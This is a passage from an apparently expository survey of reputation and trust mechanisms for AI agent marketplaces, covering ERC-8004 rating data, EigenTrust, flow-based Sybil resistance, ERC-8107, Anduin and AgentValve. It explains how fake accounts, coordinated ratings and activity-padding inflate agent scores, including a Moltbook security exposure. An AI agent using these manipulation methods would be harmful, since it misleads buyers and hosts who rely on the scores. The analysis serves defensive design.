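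Switching to the beta formula would do little to stop an agent from raising its score with invented outcomes. An agent with 30 good outcomes and 10 bad ones needs 60 invented good ones to bring its plain mean to 0.9, and 68 to bring its beta score there. The formula corrects for short records, but it counts invented outcomes the same as real ones.

Lowering a good score takes fewer ratings than raising a poor one. If the lowest rating is 0, an attacker needs *n*(*m* − *τ*)/*τ* bottom ratings to lower the mean of *n* ratings from *m* to *τ*. If anyone could have rated the logistics firm's agent when it had done only 40 jobs, a competitor with three accounts could have shut it out of the market. An agent with 40 ratings and a mean of 85 would need 20 top ratings to rise to 90.

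### Whether raters had dealt with the agent

As the table shows, almost no feedback in the registry comes with evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. But reviewers might have done business with an agent and not attached the proof. Xiong and colleagues tested for this on Base. Any payment in the digital dollar USDC through x402, a payment system for agents, requires an authorised transfer of USDC, so they checked whether each reviewer had ever sent one. Only 6.2% had, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

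This test is lenient in counting a payment to anyone, not only to the agent under review. But it is too strict in other ways, because a reviewer may have paid from a different wallet or used a free service, and a service that checks whether agents are online has no reason to pay them. So the result shows that the feedback lacks evidence, which is bad enough for a buyer, but it doesn't show that all of these reviewers had never dealt with the agents they rated.

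The few records that carry a payment proof are no more reliable. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flag 92.6% of them as coordinated, the same rate as for records without evidence. Nobody verifies the proof, so a rater can enter anything.

The evidence on the fourth condition, that manipulation should cost more than it gains, is weaker. Posting one rating on Base costs a median of $0.0027 in fees. Xiong and colleagues compare this with the payments that agents on Base have received, whose median is $0.70, or 259 times as much. But that median covers only agents with at least one payment that could be traced to them, and an agent's past earnings don't measure what an attacker would gain by changing its score. The study also did not examine whether buyers consider the scores. It shows that manipulation costs almost nothing, which makes it worth trying even for a tiny gain, but how much anyone has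 made from it is unknown.

### What a shared funder proves

Xiong and colleagues look for reviewers who may be working together by tracing who first funded each reviewer's wallet. A new wallet needs some of the chain's own currency to pay its first transaction fee, so somebody has to send it. If the first sender was also a reviewer, they trace back to whoever funded that sender. Reviewers whose funding traces back to the same source form a group, and the method also joins groups across chains. It identifies 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as possibly working together.

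A shared source of funds is suspicious, but it can be innocent. Many people buy currency on an exchange and withdraw it to a new wallet, which makes the exchange the first funder of thousands of customers who have never met. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts (programs on the chain) because they regard these as infrastructure. But exchanges commonly pay out withdrawals from ordinary accounts, and they don't mention exchanges in the paper. Two honest reviewers who used the same exchange could therefore be grouped together, so the flagged shares are best read as the proportion of reviewers who might be coordinated. It would help to know how many ordinary wallets on the same chains share a first funder, since if most do, a flagged share of 90% would be weak evidence of coordination.

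Exchanges are a less plausible explanation for the behaviour of the largest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three quarters of all the feedback on that chain, and gave a score of exactly 70 in 73% of them. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets then never made another transaction. The funding rule would have missed this operator, who paid through a smart contract, so the method can miss real groups as well as flag false ones. The evidence of mass-produced ratings is therefore strong on BNB Smart Chain, even if exchanges account for some of the flags. The figure for Base is less certain, because a few striking groups are weak evidence about nearly 2,800 flagged reviewers.

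Common control doesn't always mean an attempt to cheat. A company might run twenty wallets to test agents automatically and report honestly on all of them. It should still count as one reviewer, because the beta formula and the plain mean both treat its ratings as twenty independent opinions. Removing the flagged reviewers affects scores differently on each chain. Among agents that still have some feedback afterwards, the median score on Ethereum falls by 11 points, and by nearly 16 for agents with a valid file and a declared service, as one would expect if owners were praising their own agents. On BNB Smart Chain the median score rises by about 9 points, so the flagged reviewers there had been harsher than the rest.

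### Who should do the filtering

The designers of ERC-8004 never meant buyers to rely on a raw average. De Rossi and colleagues wrote in the first draft that scoring would probably happen outside the blockchain, in specialised services. In the later draft on Ethereum's site, the designers warn that results are open to Sybil attacks unless the user selects which reviewers to count, and they say the protocol contributes by making the signals public in a common format. On this view, Xiong and colleagues have confirmed the designers' own warning that unfiltered data is unreliable.

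A host that already knows ten reliable reviewers can count only their ratings in the registry and ignore those from thousands of fake wallets. But the average reviewer on Base has rated about nine agents, out of more than 50,000 on that chain, so ten reviewers would leave nearly every agent unrated. To cover more agents, the host needs a way to recognise good reviewers it doesn't know. Xiong and colleagues point out that the ratings of reviewers that the registry's designers were counting on do not exist yet, and that outside scoring services have to work from the same poor records. One such service, Helixa, calculates its own score for agents on Base, but this helps only the buyers who use Helixa.

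Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team and revised the paper in response to its comments. They make six recommendations:

1. Define one test of whether a registered agent is live, and hide agents that fail it.
2. Give every tag a unit, a range and a direction, and reserve one tag for an overall rating on a fixed scale.
3. Replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, keep values within their range, limit how much one reviewer can contribute, and give more weight to scores that rest on many separate reviewers with evidence.
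4. Require each record to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least count feedback with and without evidence separately.
5. Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example with a deposit that a dishonest rater can lose.
6. Limit influence per principal instead of per address, using shared funding or an attested identity to group reviewers, and extend the ban on rating one's own agent to the owner's whole group.

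The first two would be fairly easy to adopt and would make the data more useful even if nobody were cheating. A median helps when an agent has hundreds of ratings, because an attacker needs about as many fake ratings as there are honest ones to control it. For an agent with two ratings, an attacker needs only two or three fakes, which cost less than a cent in total on Base. Verified payments would raise that cost, but an owner can pay their own agent from a second wallet and get most of the money back.

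Grouping reviewers by funder would bring the exchange problem into the registry. If thousands of honest customers of one exchange had to share a single reviewer's influence, their ratings would hardly count. Attested identities would avoid this, but like any binding of accounts to principals, they would reduce privacy and exclude some people. Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested any of the six changes.

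### A second look at Ethereum

OB-David's post on the research forum ethresear.ch, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, analyses only the registry on Ethereum, up to 9 June 2026. It finds that 95.2% of agents have no raters, and Xiong and colleagues' totals give the same share. Of the rated agents in OB-David's count, about nine in ten have exactly one rater. An agent with a single good rating has a beta score of 2/3, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the score gives almost no information about most rated agents on Ethereum.

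The studies differ on how many agents were registered in bulk. OB-David classifies about 61% as batch registrations, while Xiong and colleagues find that 48% came from transactions that registered several agents at once. Ethereum gained only about 2,000 agents between the two cut-off dates, which is unlikely to explain the gap, so the studies probably define a batch differently.

OB-David also finds that agents with more activity on the chain tend to have better reputations, after adjustment. This doesn't necessarily support the scores. OB-David suggests that active agents have more chances to receive feedback, and Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that an owner who keeps an agent busy may also be arranging its ratings. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

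Most of the feedback in OB-David's data comes from ordinary accounts, and registered agents rarely rate each other. OB-David takes this as a sign that people still drive the system, but a program can also run an ordinary account, as the 80 wallets on Base illustrate. One reader of the post suggested that agents may be rating each other elsewhere, with only a few of those ratings recorded on the blockchain. OB-David agreed that high fees on Ethereum probably keep much of this feedback off the blockchain, and pointed to the greater activity on Base. But the extra feedback on Base is mostly the kind that Xiong and colleagues flag.

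### Whether reputation changes how agents behave

Reputation can protect a network by helping members avoid bad agents. It may also make agents behave better because they want to protect their own reputations, as Friedman and Resnick assume of the players in their model. Experiments are needed to show whether agents built on language models respond in this way.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested the effect of reputation with a system called RepuNet. They created 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and prompted ten to look after their own interests, even at others' expense, and the other ten to seek mutual benefit. In one earlier experiment that the paper cites, agents sharing a fishery took too many fish and exhausted it. In another, a single betrayal often led an agent to stop cooperating for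 good.

RepuNet uses prompts instead of a fixed formula. After each meeting, an agent writes a short judgement of its partner and a score from −1 to 1. It also assesses how others probably see it. It may gossip about the partner to a third agent, which decides how much of the gossip to believe. Agents then choose whether to keep or cut their links with one another, and these links affect whom they meet next.

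The agents played three games, five runs of each. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. In the second game, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that helps everyone but is inconvenient. In the third, an investor handed money to a trustee, who could share the proceeds as agreed or keep more. Ren and colleagues also ran the games with parts of the system removed. The table shows the share of cooperative choices over the last five rounds.

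| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| No gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The difference is very large and appears in every game. Results in the prisoner's dilemma were similar with two other models, Qwen3 plus (0.95 with RepuNet, 0.10 without) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.95 and 0.25). Gossip added little. About 90% of it was positive in the energy-saving game, where Ren and colleagues measured it, so it would have given agents few warnings about cheats. The paper states that cooperation is below 20% without reputations, but its own figures for gossip without reputations are between 26% and 46% and vary a lot between runs.

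Better choice of partners can't explain all of this, because RepuNet also changed how agents acted. If all 20 agents played equally often, an overall cooperation rate of 93% means that the ten self-interested agents cooperated at least 86% of the time. Without RepuNet, by the same reasoning, even the ten cooperative agents cooperated at most 18% of the time.

It is less clear which part of the system caused this. The prompts asked agents to write about how others see them, and Ren and colleagues hoped this would encourage good behaviour. The wording alone may lead a model to behave well, even if no other agent reads what it writes. The version without reputations removed both the self-assessments and the judgements of others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the risk of losing partners. A version in which agents assessed themselves but no agent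 could act on the assessments would help to separate the two.

The experiment also left out most of what goes wrong in ERC-8004. The 20 agents could not return under new names, nobody ran several accounts, and each judgement followed either an actual meeting or gossip from another player. An agent on a real marketplace also has a principal, who can rewrite its prompt or replace its model when it loses business. Reputation can therefore influence the agent's conduct even if the agent never sees its own score.

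## Community: standing that comes from other members

The marketplace host gave the logistics firm's agent 0.4 for community because two older members had recommended it. A firm with fifty agents can have them all vouch for one another, so the score is useful only if the host considers who is making the recommendations, which requires knowing how the members are connected.

The connections form a graph in which each member is a point and each link runs from one member to another that it trusts, with a number for how much. Some links come from vouching, where a member signs a statement that it relies on another. A vouch is deliberate, but it takes almost no effort to write. Other links come from dealings such as payments. These are harder to fake in bulk because they cost money, at least when the money goes to a stranger, but a payment doesn't always show trust, since a buyer may regret it.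 Both kinds of link have a direction, so a thousand new accounts can declare trust in a bank without the bank trusting them.

A network can compute one global score per member, which is the same for every viewer. It can also compute personalised scores, which depend on whose viewpoint the calculation starts from. Many methods start from trust seeds, which are members the network trusts at the outset and uses to derive trust in others.

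### EigenTrust

EigenTrust (2003) was designed to help people on file-sharing networks avoid members who served corrupt files. Its main idea is that a trusted member's opinion should count for more. This sounds circular, but it gives each member a definite score.

Each member *i* takes its good dealings with member *j*, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces a negative result with 0. It then divides by the total over all the members it has dealt with. The result, *c*_ij, is the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. These shares add up to 1, so a member cannot gain influence by reporting a million dealings. A member's score is the trust it receives from everyone, weighted by their own scores:

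*t*_j = Σ_i *c*_ij *t*_i.

To solve this, the network starts with any set of scores, applies the formula to get new ones, and repeats until they stop changing. The trouble is that a group of members who trust only each other can take in trust from outside and never pass it back. EigenTrust therefore mixes in the seeds at every step:

*t*_j = (1 − *a*) Σ_i *c*_ij *t*_i + *a* *p*_j.

Here *p*_j is an equal share for each seed and 0 for everybody else, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much trust weakens with each link. The formula can be pictured as a visitor who moves from member to member along the links but, with probability *a* at each step, jumps back to a seed instead. A member's score is the fraction of time the visitor spends at that member.

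In an example network, the only seed, S, trusts two honest agents, A and B, equally. A trusts only S. B splits its trust equally between S and, by mistake, an attacker's agent, X. X trusts nobody, so its share goes back to S. With *a* set to 0.2, the scores are 0.51 for S, 0.20 each for A and B, and 0.08 for X. If the attacker then adds a fake agent, Y, and X and Y trust only each other, X's score rises to 0.17, above A and B, which fall to 0.15 each.

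Adding more fake members does not raise the attacker's group above a total trust of 0.31, because all its trust has to come through B's link and a fifth is lost at each step. Raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts this total to 0.08, but it also reduces the trust that honest members far from a seed can hold. Together, all members five or more links away can hold at most 33% of the trust when *a* is 0.2, and only 3% when it is 0.5.

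The method fails without seeds. If the visitor jumps back to a member chosen at random, an attacker who owns 97 of 100 accounts will hold at least 97% of the trust.

Some later designs accept that fake accounts will gain something and try to keep the gain small. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) call this Sybil tolerance. Their scores also start from a seed and decay with distance from it.

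### Why a score that treats everyone alike can be faked

EigenTrust's collapse without seeds is an instance of a general result. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function is Sybilproof. A reputation function takes a fixed graph and returns a score for each member. It is symmetric if reputations are "invariant under relabeling of nodes" (Traupman's wording), meaning that only the pattern of links matters and no member has a special role. It is Sybilproof if members cannot improve their standing by creating extra identities and linking them as they please.

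A symmetric score, which depends only on the pattern of links between accounts, can resist fake accounts only if it ranks everyone equally, which makes it useless. Suppose Ann outranks Mal in some network. Mal creates one fake account for every existing member, including a fake Ann, and links the fakes in the same pattern as the originals. The graph now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric score must rank the fake Ann and the real one equally. Mal then controls an account that ties with Ann.

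The result applies to simple and complex formulas alike, including plain counts of recommendations, averages of ratings, and EigenTrust with random jumps. It assumes that members can freely create extra identities and links between them, so it doesn't apply to a network that binds accounts to principals.

Picking a starting point breaks the symmetry, because the attacker can copy the seed's links but cannot make the copy a seed. Breaking the symmetry is necessary for a score to be Sybilproof, but not sufficient. As X and Y showed, a fake still helped under EigenTrust with a seed, even though that score is not symmetric. Cheng and Friedman describe a general form, built on paths and flows, for scores that depend on a starting point, and give conditions under which such scores are Sybilproof. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, propose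 stronger requirements for networks whose members do work for one another.

### Paths, flows and cuts

Suppose a buyer's agent S has never dealt with the logistics firm's agent L, but knows two agents, P and Q, that have. S trusts P with up to $10 and Q with up to $5. P trusts L with up to $6, and Q trusts L with up to $8.

A path is worth only as much as its smallest link, so the path through P is worth $6 and the one through Q is worth $5. L scores 6 if S counts only the best path, and 11 if S adds up what all the paths can carry together. The higher score is the maximum flow, the most that could run from S to L if the links were pipes with those capacities. Paths that share a link also share its capacity.

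A cut is a set of links whose removal would separate S from L. The links from P to L and from S to Q form a cut with a capacity of 6 + 5 = 11. Everything that flows from S to L has to cross this cut, so no flow can exceed 11. The maximum flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut (the max-flow min-cut theorem).

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a cut to show why fake accounts don't help an attacker. In its example, two links lead from the honest part of a network into a region the attacker controls, and honest members have extended 10 units of trust over each. Inside the region, the attacker has created several fakes and given them 1,000 units of trust in each other. Every path from an honest member to a fake must use one of the two links, so the whole region can draw at most 20 units. Adding more fakes doesn't raise that limit. The attacker can raise it only by persuading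 honest members to extend more trust.

Under either rule, an attacker cannot raise its own score with fake accounts, because any trust that reaches a fake must first have come in over an honest member's link. But under maximum flow, an attacker may still overtake a rival by lowering the rival's score. Suppose S extends 10 units to V and 8 to W, and V extends 5 to W. W scores 13 and V scores 10. If V moves its link with W to a second account that nobody trusts, W drops to 8 and V is ahead. This cannot happen under the best-path rule, because V can lower W's score only if W's best path runs through V, and in that case W cannot have been ahead of V.

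People used flow to contain fakes before AI agents existed. Zhang and colleagues list Ostra, which limits unwanted messages; SumUp, which limits votes; and Bazaar, which limits fraud in online marketplaces. A host could limit votes on the agent marketplace the same way. If the links into the logistics firm's fifty agents can carry only one vote in total, the fifty agents together get one vote.

The 20 units limit what one honest member can lose when it asks on its own. If two honest members ask separately, each may learn that it can safely risk 20, and together they can lose 40 over the same two links. To limit the total, the network must track how much of each link is already in use.

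### ERC-8107: one path with no weak link

ERC-8107 is a proposed Ethereum standard that puts the single-path rule into a gate. Bryan (2025), in *ERC-8107*, takes the idea from OpenPGP, an encryption standard whose users vouch for one another's keys. The proposal has reached the review stage. It identifies agents by names from the Ethereum Name Service, such as alice.eth, and records what each named agent thinks of others on one of four levels:

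- **Unknown** is the default, when the truster has recorded nothing.
- **None** means that the truster has withdrawn an earlier endorsement.
- **Marginal** means partial trust.
- **Full** means that the truster accepts the other agent's judgement as equal to its own checks.

An endorsement can apply everywhere or only in one field, such as gaming. An agent passes if a chain of endorsements leads to it from a chosen starting agent and every link meets a minimum level. The chain may have at most ten links, and the suggested default is five. Several weak chains do not count as a strong one. GnuPG, a widely used OpenPGP program, does combine weak endorsements, and by default treats a key as valid once three marginally trusted people have signed it. Bryan leaves out this kind of combination so that a program on the blockchain can check one chain with little computation and always get the same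 result.

Suppose an open-source project receives more agent-written patches than its maintainers can read, so they decide to look only at those from agents that someone they trust has vouched for. One maintainer, Alice, acts as gatekeeper. She endorses Bob, and Bob endorses an agent called Carol, so Carol may submit patches.

Alice later endorses Carol herself, then stops working with her and withdraws the endorsement. Carol can still get in through Bob, which is fair, since Alice may have no complaint and just not want to vouch for her any longer. If Carol has submitted malicious code, ERC-8107 lets Alice deny her, which blocks every chain that starts with Alice and passes through or ends at Carol, no matter who else vouches for Carol. Earlier drafts used None for both purposes, so nobody could withdraw an endorsement without also blocking the person.

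Bob's denials have less effect on Alice's gate. If Bob denied Carol, he would break his own link to her but not a chain that reaches her through somebody else. Otherwise, Bryan reasons, any agent on a chain could veto newcomers whom nobody had asked it to judge. Also, only the owner of a name can issue denials. An assistant with permission to manage the name can withdraw endorsements on the owner's behalf, but cannot decide whose judgement the owner rejects.

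The gate is meant for ERC-8001, a companion standard for actions that several agents agree to carry out together. The coordinator of such an action names a gatekeeper and sets the minimum level, the maximum length and the field. Someone else finds a chain of endorsements for each participant, usually off the blockchain, and the contract only verifies it. Searching on the blockchain would be expensive, and attackers could raise the cost by adding many links. If the coordinator has not set up a gate, the check stops with an error instead of letting everyone in. The coordinator should check again just before the action, because somebody may have withdrawn an endorsement since the participants signed up.

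Names can change hands, and the new owner inherits the endorsements, so Bryan recommends that important ones expire within 90 days.

A more serious weakness is that the gate doesn't limit how many accounts it admits. Suppose Bob mistakenly gives Full trust to an attacker. The attacker can then endorse a thousand fakes, each with a valid three-link chain from Alice. None of them scores higher than the attacker, so the rule still prevents fakes from raising anyone's standing, but one person can now join a project as a thousand contributors. In the cut example, a thousand fakes had to share 20 units, whereas here each fake gets full admission.

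To guard against this, ERC-8107 lets the coordinator list up to ten established members, such as auditors, as required anchors, and every chain must pass through at least one. Anchors help if the mistaken endorsement lies on a route that avoids them, but not if an anchor trusts Bob, because then the attacker's thousand fakes have an anchor in their chains too. The coordinator could shorten the chains to two links, so that anchors must vouch for every participant directly, but this gives up most of the benefit of a web of trust. The path check seems best suited to rights where one fake does about as much harm as a thousand, such as reading a confidential file, and badly suited to voting.

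### Ratings from 66 million payments

Most agents do not write endorsements, but many pay for things. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research arm of the stablecoin issuer Circle, examines whether payments alone can show a buyer which new providers to trust. The study uses 66 million payments made between 23 March and 26 August 2026 over x402, the payment system for agents. In that period, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

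Anduin finds new providers for a buyer in three steps. It starts from the providers the buyer already pays, finds other buyers who pay them, and then finds the other providers those buyers use. An attacker who wants to be found this way can create any number of fake customers and have them pay the attacker's own service, which costs only transaction fees because the attacker gets the money back. But each fake customer must also pay a provider that the buyer already pays, and the attacker doesn't recover that money.

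Ramji and colleagues tried three ways of scoring the routes. Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a known provider. One fellow customer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to the candidate, and another has paid $1 to each.

- Maximum flow gives the candidate 4, because everything must pass through the buyer's own $4.
- The summed rating gives each fellow customer a separate copy of the buyer's $4. The first adds 4 and the second adds 1, for a total of 5.
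- The amplified rating pools the two copies into $8, which the first customer can use in full, so the candidate scores 8.

The last two deliberately loosen the limit because, with plain maximum flow, many candidates reach the ceiling set by the buyer's own spending and tie. This happened for 78% of buyers.

Ramji and colleagues prove that, for all three ratings, an attacker who pays *m* dollars to outside providers can give its service a score of at most *m*, however many fakes it creates. They then tested accuracy on 813 buyers. They ranked each buyer's candidates, about 381 on average, using 90 days of payments up to 21 June, and checked the rank of the first new provider the buyer paid in the next 30 days. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to reach first place, or the top 25, on all 813 lists. The table compares Anduin with three simpler rankings. Its Anduin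 results use payment amounts plus fees, the version for which the paper calculates attack costs.

| Ranking | Chosen provider beats a random candidate | Chosen provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 81% | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by fellow customers | 75% | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of fellow customers | 88% | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
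| Anduin, maximum flow | 76% | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, summed | 87% | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 87% | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The useful comparison is between the amplified rating and the count of fellow customers. They are about equally accurate, but the amplified rating costs 23 times as much to manipulate, or 20% of everything the 813 buyers had spent. The gap narrows to a factor of 11 for the top 25. (The paper's headline accuracy for Anduin is slightly higher, at 23.6%, but it comes from a version that weights payments differently.)

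These are still small sums. Of the 813 buyers, the one who spent the most had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on that buyer's list for $291. The study did not measure what a fraudulent provider could earn from that position, so it is unclear whether the cost would deter anyone.

The accuracy figures show how well a ranking predicts whom a buyer will pay next, but buyers sometimes pay for bad services. Over half of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment, which could mean that the buyer was disappointed or needed the service only once. The test population is also unusual. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window paid anyone in the next 30 days, and the 813 are those among them who tried an established provider they had never paid before.

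The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays. When services cost a cent, an attacker could easily become a known provider by running an honest service for a while. Suppose a buyer has spent $5 there. The attacker's fake customers can now each pay $5 to this provider and $5 to the service the attacker wants to promote, and all the money stays with the attacker. Under the summed and amplified ratings, each fake adds 5 to the score. Twenty fakes would add 100, and the fees for their 40 transactions would total about 68 cents at the rate Ramji and colleagues use. Plain maximum flow would limit the gain to 5, because the buyer's own link carries no more than that. So the ratings that predict well lose their protection when the assumption fails, which is a strong reason to check known providers before relying on them.

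### Reserving trust while money is at risk

AgentValve uses the graph to authorise payments rather than to rank providers. A payment goes through only if the links between buyer and provider have enough free capacity, and the contract then reserves that capacity so no other payment can rely on it. This prevents the problem in which two honest members each risked 20 units over the same two links.

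Suppose agent E pays agent C $5, and the only path runs through B. The contract sends the money and marks $5 as reserved on the links from E to B and from B to C. What happens next depends on E:

- If E reports that the service was good, the contract frees both links and adds a direct link from E to C worth $5. Next time E can pay C without going through B.
- If E is neutral or says nothing before the deadline, the contract frees both links and changes nothing else.
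- If E reports that the service was bad, the $5 disappears from both links for good.

If C provides bad service, B trusts C less and E trusts B less for having vouched for C, but E does not get its money back.

Zhang and colleagues prove that under AgentValve, the money honest members have at risk with attackers at any moment is no more than the total capacity of the links from honest members into the attackers' region. They tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities, on artificial networks and on one built from Ethereum transactions. They also tested two policies that set payment limits from global scores, one based on the number of good reports and the other on their value. With 10,000 fakes, both policies approved 10,000 times the capacity of the links into the region, while AgentValve never exceeded it, which shows that the program does what the proof requires. The comparison is weak,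 because Zhang and colleagues gave the two policies no defence against fakes and set their limits to grow in proportion to the number of identities.

Authorising an AgentValve payment over one direct link costs between 4 and 21 cents at the Ethereum prices assumed in the paper. According to the paper, this should be the common case, since 87% of the transfers in its data went to someone the sender had paid before. A path of eight links would cost roughly 11 to 56 cents. That is cheap for a $50 purchase, but the median x402 payment in Anduin's data is one cent. AgentValve would have to run on a cheaper blockchain, or cover many small payments with one reservation, to make sense for most of what agents now buy.

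The guarantee covers risk at one moment but does not limit losses over time. A provider that serves honest buyers well gains capacity from each good report, and can later cheat for the larger amount. A provider can also cheat repeatedly if buyers cannot tell before the deadline that the work was bad, because the contract then frees the capacity and the provider can take the same amount again. A longer deadline would catch more fraud but tie up honest members' capacity for longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest different deadlines for different services but leave the design open.

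Attackers can also do damage as buyers, by buying from honest agents and falsely reporting bad service, which destroys trust along the whole path. AgentValve restricts this by limiting the length of paths and by letting attackers send payments through honest members only to the extent that they have already paid honest members and reported good service. With a limit of ten links, attackers can destroy at most $9 of trust between honest members for each dollar they pay them. On the network built from Ethereum data, the average damage peaked at 3.6 times the payment. The calculation ignores refunds, so an attacker who gets one from an honest seller pays less for the same damage. Attackers can also tie up capacity without destroying it, by repeatedly making payments and staying silent until the deadline.

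All of this depends on the trust seeds that create the network's first links. The paper calls them TrustRoots and assumes they are honest. If a seed were dishonest, or extended large amounts of trust to agents it had not checked, the links into the attackers' region would be wide from the start. The proof would still hold, but the number it guarantees would be too large to be useful.

### Honest agents that nobody knows

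The main objection to all these methods is that they reward connections. An honest agent that has just joined has no links and therefore no community score, which may make it hard to get the dealings that would create links. Anduin gives a buyer no ratings until that buyer has paid someone, and it cannot rate a provider until some fellow customer has used that provider. Of the more than 50,000 providers in the full data, only 3,649 had at least two buyers during the 90-day window, the study's condition for including them in the test.

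Even agents that have links may not have enough to make a payment. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of agents on the network they built from Ethereum data and tried to send a modest payment between each pair. A path existed for every pair, but 44 of the payments were larger than the links could carry. With paths limited to ten links, AgentValve approved only 50. Under the same limit, it approved nearly all payments on artificial networks where every agent had six outgoing links. AgentValve would therefore probably work well in a busy market, but in one as thin as today's it would refuse about half of the payments, and most of those refused may be honest.

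No formula can distinguish an honest newcomer from a fake account created this morning using the graph alone. Both appear as a point with no incoming links, so any rule that raises the standing of one also raises the other's. The host therefore needs information from outside the graph, and the proposals differ in what information they use.

In AgentValve, a new provider can pay a non-refundable $10 to get a link worth $10 from a trust seed, if the seed's budget allows it. A cheat would have to spend $10 for the chance to take $10, so creating many fakes brings no profit at first. An honest provider gets more for the fee, because it can reuse the $10 of capacity as long as buyers don't complain, and good reports add to that capacity. Like any entry fee, though, the fee can shut out principals who can't afford it. A new buyer can make a first payment through a seed without paying such a fee.

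Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list of providers. They argue that the problem soon shrinks, since a single payment produces some recommendations. This argument is fair for buyers, who can always choose to spend a cent, but weaker for providers, who have to wait for someone else to choose them.

A host can also avoid making the problem needlessly worse by distinguishing an agent with no community score from one that several members have denied, rather than recording both as zero. The marketplace already requires only identity and reputation for trading, so the logistics firm's agent can meet other members before it asks to vote. Similarly, the open-source maintainers could read one short patch from an unknown agent each week and still require vouching for larger ones.

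None of this helps a group of honest agents that deal mainly with one another, for example because they serve customers in a language few other members use. Such a group has many links inside it and few leading in, just like the attacker's region in the cut example. Maximum flow limits the trust the whole group can draw to what those few links can carry. The host can give the group more by choosing one of its members as a seed, but it has to know the group exists and have some other reason to believe its members are honest. Whoever picks the seeds therefore largely decides which communities the network will trust, and that choice deserves at least as much scrutiny as the formula.

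## Engagement: what activity shows about an agent

The marketplace host gave the logistics firm's agent 0.6 for engagement after six months of activity. A host could base such a score on the account's age, its posts and replies, the votes it received, the jobs it finished, or the number of members it dealt with. Apart from age, which grows even when the account does nothing, these counts bear on four properties:

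- **Volume** is how much the agent does, such as 400 jobs or 3,000 posts.
- **Regularity** is how evenly it spaces its actions. A common measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between actions divided by the average gap. It is 0 for an agent that posts exactly every four hours and about 1 for one that posts at random moments.
- **Reciprocity** is how often contact goes both ways. If an agent comments on ten members' posts and two of them ever comment on its own, its reciprocity is 20%.
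- **Quality** is how good the contributions are, which a host usually has to infer from votes or accepted work.

### Why human communities count activity

Many websites for people grant rights in return for activity. Discourse, which runs many online forums, promotes newcomers by default after they have opened five topics, read 30 posts and spent ten minutes reading. To reach the next level, they must visit on 15 days, spend an hour reading, read 100 posts, reply in three topics, and give and receive at least one like. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has traditionally required 15 points to vote a post up, 125 to vote one down and 2,000 to edit other people's posts without review. An upvote earns the author 10 points, so two are enough to start voting posts up. English Wikipedia lets an account edit lightly protected pages once it is four days old and has made ten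 edits. It requires 30 days and 500 edits for pages on the most disputed subjects.

Such thresholds assume that taking part requires effort, that effort shows commitment, and that commitment predicts good conduct. This reasoning works fairly well for people because the burden falls mostly on those the threshold is meant to keep out. A keen Wikipedia editor would make 500 edits anyway, so the threshold only makes them wait. Someone who just wants to slant one disputed article has to make 500 edits they don't care about, which takes nearly 17 hours at two minutes each.

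Some people still game activity thresholds. Wikipedia's rules against gaming the system describe an editor who makes ten trivial edits, waits until the fourth day and then makes contentious changes to a protected page. Administrators can withdraw the right to edit protected pages, but only after somebody notices. Good behaviour among long-standing members does not prove that the threshold works, since people who behave well are probably more likely to stay.

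All three premises are weaker for agents. A program can make 500 trivial edits in minutes with little effort. Its activity can also continue without anyone staying committed, because a principal who sets a timer once gets a post every day until somebody switches the agent off. Even a committed principal may be committed to fraud. Long participation may teach a person a community's customs and give them friends they would hate to lose, but an agent that keeps no memory between sessions learns nothing from its earlier posts.

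### Who was behind the accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Votes count toward a public score called karma. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), an agent registered with an API key (a password for software) and could optionally link itself to a human operator.

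Three days after the launch, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions more with a simple program, and Moltbook had no way to tell whether an agent or a person had written a post. The database also exposed every agent's key, so an intruder could have taken over a well-known account along with its karma and history. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz reporting it.

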